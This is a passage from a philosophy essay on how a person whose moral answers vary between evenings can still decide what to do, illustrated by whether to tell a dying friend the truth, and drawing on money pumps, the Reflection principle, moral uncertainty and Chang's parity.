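| Reflection from both evenings ends in the same place | No loss, if the person reflects before acting | No loss, if the person reflects before acting |
| Reflection from the two evenings ends in different places | Each evening's ideal future is nearly worthless by the other's standard | Each evening's ideal future is somewhat worse by the other's standard |

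The bottom left corner is alarming because it would mean that if someone could shape the whole future as they wished on Monday, they might see almost nothing of value in that future on Tuesday. They would have as much reason to keep power from their Monday self as from a stranger whose values they didn't share.

Carlsmith comes closest to stating this argument. He starts from the worry that an AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future and asks why it doesn't apply to other people too. He then applies it to a single person whose values change slightly over time. Someone who took the worry seriously enough would trust only "this precise person-moment" with power, and that moment would be over by the time they finished the thought. Carlsmith says this isn't Yudkowsky's view and doesn't recommend it himself, and it is hard to find anyone who defends it. But he argues that the premises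 lead in this direction unless someone adds a reason to stop, such as evidence that human values converge on reflection.

The argument works only if each differing answer reveals a separate value system, which defenders of the distribution view and the error view both deny. The construction view is more compatible with the argument, but an answer made up on the spot may not amount to a system that anyone could optimise. Lasting drift, like Callard's change of heart about books, would fit the argument best.

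Even then, the person still cares about honesty on the "no" evenings and about sparing the friend pain on the "yes" evenings. Their weights have changed, but no dimension has dropped out, whereas Yudkowsky's clearest examples remove one entirely. By the first formula above, the loss from a change in weights is 8%. It could be much larger if the person simply adds up the goods or has unusual power over what happens. Most people deciding what to say at a bedside have very little such power, although they can still do something one evening that they can't undo the next.

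## Deciding whether varying values can guide action

Suppose the person with the dying friend learns that their box holds eight yes tickets and two no tickets, and that its contents never change. On the distribution view, their value is stable. But they still have to choose whether to tell the friend, and it isn't obvious how a value that gives different answers on different evenings can help them decide.

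### Paying to swap letters

Suppose the person writes two letters to the friend, one that tells the truth and one that leaves it out. A solicitor will post one of them at the end of the month. He holds the letter the person preferred yesterday, and each evening he offers to swap it for the other letter, charging a fee of 1.

Two successive answers differ 32% of the time, so someone who swaps whenever their answer changes pays about 3.2 over ten offers. Someone who acts on the whole distribution of their answers leaves the truthful letter with the solicitor from the start and pays nothing.

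The comparison is a little unfair, because the solicitor who keeps swapping gets something for the money. They post the letter they prefer on the last evening, which is the other letter one time in five. But they could have had the same result for an average fee of 0.32 by ignoring the first nine offers and considering only the tenth. This never costs more than swapping whenever their preference changes, whatever answers they give during the month. On average, then, about 2.9 of the 3.2 they pay in fees is wasted.

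Swapping makes more sense when each day's choice matters in itself. Suppose someone rents one of two paintings, looks at it every evening, and gets extra pleasure worth b when it is the one they prefer that evening. Compared with always keeping their usual favourite, swapping gains them 0.2b per evening and costs them 0.32 in fees, so it is worthwhile if b is more than 1.6. Swapping also makes sense if the answers drift, because someone who changes their mind once and for good pays a single fee and then has what they want.

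Telling a friend in person differs from both cases because nobody can take it back. Suppose the proportions were reversed, with two yes tickets and eight no tickets. If the person acted on each evening's answer, they would have an 89% chance of telling the friend within ten evenings, even though they favoured silence on most evenings. When one option is irreversible, acting on each day's answer gives that option too much weight, because a single yes decides the matter.

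*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a money pump as a series of trades in which someone sees every decision coming and still pays for something they could have kept for free. The usual victim prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so they pay for each trade and end up with what they started with. The person with the letters doesn't have cyclic preferences on any evening. Their loss is also likely rather than certain, because they have about a 9% chance of giving the same answer eleven times in a row and paying nothing.

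### Expecting to disagree with oneself tomorrow

The closest parallel in the study of belief concerns the Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, explains it as the idea that people should treat their future selves as experts. Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, gives the formula

P(H | Pnew(H) = r) = r

where P is a person's present credence, or degree of belief, and Pnew is their future credence. If you suppose that you will be 70% confident of rain tomorrow, then on that supposition you should be 70% confident now. It follows that your credence today should equal the average of the credences you might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

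Van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates the principle is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person but together guarantee a loss. Rescorla reports that most philosophers still find the principle implausible. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) trace much of the dispute to the question of whether people know their own credences.

They imagine an agent who is about to flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, she will become certain that it did. If it lands tails, she will fail to take this in and will remain 50% confident of heads. Her credence in heads today is 0.5, but her average credence tomorrow is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so she violates Reflection.

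She could violate it because she is unstable or because she is non-introspective. The unstable agent always knows her own credences but abandons something she was sure of. Today she is certain that if the coin lands heads, she will know it. Tomorrow, if she is unsure how it landed, she will think it may well have landed heads without her knowing. The non-introspective agent keeps her earlier certainty but can't tell how confident she is. If she could tell that she was unsure, she would work out that the coin had landed tails.

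Zollman and Dorst test both agents against a bookie who knows no more than they do. In the "sportsbook" version, the agent posts a price for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the bookie may buy or sell at that price. He buys one ticket today for $0.50. If she posts $1 tomorrow, he keeps his ticket and collects $1. If she posts $0.50 again, the coin must have landed tails, so he sells her two worthless tickets for $0.50 each. She loses $0.50 either way.

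In the "offered-bets" version, the bookie proposes the bets, and she accepts any that look fair or better. Today he buys ten tickets from her for $5, and tomorrow he offers to sell one back for $0.99. If she accepts, the coin landed heads and she loses $4.99 overall. If she refuses, it landed tails, so he sells her twenty worthless tickets for $10 and she loses $5 overall.

The non-introspective agent can escape both traps by observing her own behaviour. When she notices that she is about to post $0.50, or that she has just refused the ticket at $0.99, she can infer that the coin landed tails. But once she knows this, she no longer violates Reflection. The unstable agent already knew her own credences, so she learns nothing by observing what she does.

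In the "fixed-option" version, the bookie must name all his bets for both days in advance, so he can't adapt them to what the agent does. He can still guarantee that the unstable agent loses money by offering two bets. Today's bet costs her $1 if the coin lands heads and she knows it, pays her $2 if it lands tails, and costs her $100 if it lands heads without her knowing, an outcome she considers impossible. Tomorrow's bet pays $0 if she knows the coin landed heads. Otherwise it pays her $7 for heads and costs her $3 for tails. She accepts each bet when he offers it, and she loses at least $1 however the coin lands. No fixed set of bets can guarantee a loss for the non-introspective agent in this way.

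| | Unstable agent | Non-introspective agent |
|---|---|---|
| She posts prices | Certain loss | Certain loss, unless she learns from her own price |
| The bookie offers bets and adapts to her replies | Certain loss | Certain loss, unless she learns from her own refusal |
| The bookie fixes all his bets in advance | Certain loss | No certain loss |

The non-introspective agent is safe from fixed bets because she has good reason to let her future self decide for her. Tomorrow she will be either certain and right about the coin or as confident as she is today, so waiting can't make her decisions worse. She could satisfy Reflection by ignoring the coin and keeping her confidence at 0.5, but she would be less well informed. Zollman and Dorst find that approach needlessly rule-bound. They conclude that the unstable agent is incoherent and leave open whether the non-introspective one is.

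### How far the result applies to values

Wlodek Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund University, treats Dutch books and money pumps as arguments of the same kind, and suggests that the forms of exploitation in them share a common feature. So it is reasonable to look for a version of Reflection that applies to values. Under one version, the weight a person gives to honesty tonight should equal the average weight they expect to give it tomorrow.

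Someone who keeps swapping letters breaks this rule. They act as if honesty had all the weight on a "yes" evening and none on a "no" evening, though on either they should expect to give it an average weight of 0.8 tomorrow. Someone who acts on the whole distribution gives honesty a weight of 0.8 tonight and expects to do the same tomorrow. The swapper resembles the unstable agent, who also knows what she wants at every moment but still loses money.

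The person would not do well to let tomorrow's self decide if they have nothing new to learn by then. Tomorrow's answer will match the answer on some other random evening 68% of the time, while always saying yes will match it 80% of the time. But if the friend's doctor is due to call in the morning, waiting could be well worth it.

The parallel has limits. A coin toss determines which tickets pay out, whatever anyone thinks, but no ticket pays out if honesty matters more than kindness. The swapper's loss is clear only because they want the money equally every evening. On the distribution view, tomorrow's self isn't an expert on what the person values, since tomorrow's answer is drawn from the same distribution as tonight's. The error view fits Reflection better, because on that view each answer is evidence about a fixed fact.

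Even for beliefs, people should not always trust their future selves. Van Fraassen (1995) acknowledges that critics' examples mostly resemble the story of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would soon impair his judgment. If the person knows that sleeping badly makes them say no, they shouldn't give tomorrow's no much weight if they sleep badly tonight.

Zollman and Dorst's discussion of noise is the part of their work closest to the ten evenings. They describe a hypothesis from cognitive science that people with a credence of 0.6 in a claim act by imagining a few possibilities, each with a 60% chance of favouring the claim, and following the result, rather than by looking up the credence itself. Since one result doesn't reveal the underlying 0.6, such people could act on their credences and still not know what they are.

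Noise also makes the betting test harder to apply, because a bookie can't guarantee a win against someone who responds partly at random, even if that person's underlying credences are plainly inconsistent. Zollman and Dorst suggest judging the underlying dispositions as if there were no noise, but they aren't sure how much the bookie should then know. If the same approach works for values, varied draws from a steady box needn't be irrational. The swapper's mistake is treating each draw as the whole box.

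### Following the majority or weighing the answers

The simplest alternative is to count the answers and act on the most frequent one. The person with the dying friend would then tell the friend the truth, pay no fees and act in line with their answer on eight evenings out of ten, but they would ignore how much was at stake on the other two.

People who are unsure which moral theory is true face a similar problem. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that such people should, where possible, multiply how good an act is under each theory by the probability that the theory is true, add the results, and choose the act with the highest total. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the general reason for such a rule. A good decision rule considers all of an act's possible outcomes, including the less likely ones, and weights them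 by their probability.

Suppose the person favours telling the friend on eight evenings out of ten and silence on the other two. Telling seems better by 1 on the "yes" evenings, and silence seems better by 5 on the "no" evenings. The weighted total is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the person should stay silent even though they usually favour telling. With this eight-to-two split, the same is true whenever silence's advantage on a "no" evening is more than four times telling's advantage on a "yes" evening.

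Weighing the answers can also favour a compromise. The person could ask the friend how much they want to know. On "yes" evenings they might rate telling at 10, asking at 9 and silence at 0, and on "no" evenings they might rate silence at 10, asking at 6 and telling at 0. Asking averages 8.4, compared with 8 for telling and 2 for silence, but a tally of favourites would rule it out because it never ranks first.

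This method needs the same scale every evening, but a 5 on a miserable evening may mean no more than a 1 on a calm one. The problem is harder when the method is applied to moral theories, since two theories may have no common unit at all. One person can at least reread last week's ratings and ask whether they still seem right, though their mood while rereading may affect the answer too.

The right weights also depend on whether the error view or the distribution view is correct, even though both predict the same answers for the next evening. On the distribution view, the noes deserve a weight of 0.2 because they are a fifth of what the person values. On the error view, the noes are misreadings of a fixed value. If the person misreads it 20% of the time and had no idea beforehand which way it pointed, eight yeses and two noes make the value 4,096 times as likely to favour telling as silence.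 The person should then stay silent only if the noes matter more than 4,000 times as much as the yeses, so the right action tonight can depend on which view is correct.

### Averaging one's own answers

If the differing answers contain errors, averaging should cancel some of them. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging helped about a tenth as much as getting a second person's opinion when people guessed again immediately, and about a third as much when they waited three weeks.

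*The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) cites several later studies that also found a benefit from averaging one person's guesses, again smaller than the benefit of averaging across people. The benefit can be very small. In *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports a survey question about a distance. Respondents' first guesses were off by 918 km on average and their second guesses by 967 km. The average of the two was off by 916 km, only 2 km less than the first guess alone.

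All these questions had correct answers, so the researchers could tell that averaging helped. On the error view, a question about one's values has a correct answer too. The person can't average a yes and a no, but they can go with the majority. If they misread their value 20% of the time, and the errors are independent from one evening to the next, the majority answer from eleven evenings will be right about 99% of the time. Averaging helped more after the longer wait in Vul and Pashler's study, which suggests that the person should spread those evenings out.

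On the distribution view, averaging doesn't bring the person closer to a correct answer, because each answer was already a true expression of their value. Answering on more evenings gives them a better estimate of the distribution of their answers, but they still have to decide what to do about it. On either view, averaging can't remove a bias that shifts every answer in the same direction. For example, someone who always asks "Would I end their hope?" could answer on a thousand evenings without learning how much the wording matters.

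### When both options are permissible

Perhaps the person doesn't need a single answer. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Her example is someone choosing between a career in law, which offers financial security, and one in philosophy, which offers intellectual excitement. Overall, the two careers are close in value. A slightly higher salary in law may well leave the choice as hard as before, whereas it would make law the better option if the two were exactly equal.

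Telling the friend and staying silent could be on a par in this way. Having the friend's sister in the room might make telling them a little better but still leave it on a par with silence. The person could then reasonably choose either on any given evening, and their differing answers wouldn't show a change in value or an error. Parity doesn't explain why they say yes eight times rather than five, but perhaps the value of the options doesn't have to explain that.

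A problem arises when the person makes several such choices in a row. Suppose the sister visits on Friday and leaves that night. The person could tell the friend with the sister there but chooses to stay silent. On Saturday they choose to tell the friend alone. Each choice was between options on a par, so each was permissible. But the person ends up doing something worse than what they could have done on Friday.

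In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang (2005) calls cases like this value pumps. She answers that earlier choices limit later ones. Once the person has chosen silence over telling the friend with the sister present, they may no longer choose to tell the friend alone, though that would have been permissible if the sister had never come. Chang thinks this distinguishes parity from equality, because no series of swaps between equally good things can leave anyone worse off.

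*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* objects that this commits the sunk cost fallacy, in which people let costs they can't recover affect what they do next. If someone has half built a canal, the money already spent is no reason to finish it. By Saturday the sister has gone, so on this argument her visit is no reason to keep silent. The person may use Friday's choice to break the tie, but they don't have to.

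The objection rests on a conflict between three principles. The first is that it is less rational to make a series of choices that you know will end worse than another series you could have made. The second is that a series is only as rational as the choices in it. The third is that, when only the value of the options matters, only the options now available count. Consider Saturday's choice between telling the friend alone and staying silent. Together, the principles favour silence if the person passed up a better way of telling on Friday, and telling if they passed up a better way of staying silent. But Saturday's options are the same in both cases, so by the third principle the answer should be the same too.

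*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* gives up the principle about series of choices. It compares the person on Friday and the same person on Saturday to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player chooses rationally and both do worse than they could have. If the comparison holds, people can money-pump themselves without being any less rational.

That may be true of someone who wakes up on Saturday with no plan, but it is less convincing for someone who can see on Friday what is coming. If they know they have an 80% chance of saying yes on Saturday, choosing silence on Friday mostly means choosing to tell the friend alone. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, describes a similar "foresight response" in defence of people with cyclic preferences, who may foresee the exploitation and refuse to trade at all. He designs a pump that works despite this response, but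 nobody has designed one for the person at the bedside, who can take Friday's better option.

Some philosophers doubt that parity exists. One of Chang's main arguments for it compares Mozart with a series of sculptors, from a terrible one up to Michelangelo, each only slightly better than the last. Mozart is clearly more creative than the terrible sculptor, and a slight improvement shouldn't make two artists impossible to compare, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) replies that the argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", much as removing grains of sand one at a time can seem to prove that a single grain is a heap. If Elson is right, telling and silence may be incomparable. The practical difference would be limited, since Chang agrees that choosing either of two incomparable options is not a mistake and that such options also give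 rise to value pumps.

### Committing to one answer

The person could also settle the matter by deciding. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. Once people intend to do something, they normally stop deliberating about it and plan other things around it. This helps people who have limited time and have to coordinate with others. If the person decides to tell the friend on Sunday, the sister can book a train.

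Bratman also warned that people can't create a reason to do something just by intending to do it. If they could, a foolish plan would become less foolish as soon as someone adopted it. So on his account, the decision makes the person's conduct steadier but doesn't make honesty matter more.

Chang (2017) goes further and thinks that when a person's other reasons are on a par, they can create a new reason by putting their will behind one of the options, as people do when they commit to a spouse or a cause. The person with the dying friend might commit to being someone who doesn't hide things from this friend. They would then have most reason to tell the friend, although they didn't before. Unlike a promise, such a commitment doesn't need anyone else to accept it.

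Harry Frankfurt's idea of wholeheartedness lies somewhere between these. A person is wholehearted when they stand behind a desire without reservation. In a 1987 essay, Frankfurt compared making up one's mind to checking a sum, which a person can reasonably stop doing once they are confident that further checks would give the same total. Someone who expects to answer no on two evenings in ten lacks that confidence. Frankfurt later denied that an ambivalent person can become wholehearted merely by an act of will, which is hard to reconcile with the power that Chang describes.

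Committing to one answer is riskier the earlier a person does it. Someone who commits after a single evening has a 20% chance of choosing the rarer answer, and their consistency afterwards will hide how little the choice was based on. Keeping a tally for eleven evenings and then committing to the more frequent answer reduces that chance to about 1%. If the two options are on a par, committing early does less harm, since neither answer would have been a mistake.

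Committing to an answer may also change how often a person gives it. If arguing for an answer makes them more likely to give it later, living by it probably does too, and the opposite answer may become rare. Their values would have drifted, but they would have caused this on purpose, and it is hard to see why they should regret it unless they had committed to the wrong answer.

The person also needs to know when to reconsider. Answering no on an ordinary evening gives them little reason to change the plan, because they expected such answers when they made it. If the friend says on Saturday that they would rather not know, that is new information, and the person should think again before Sunday.
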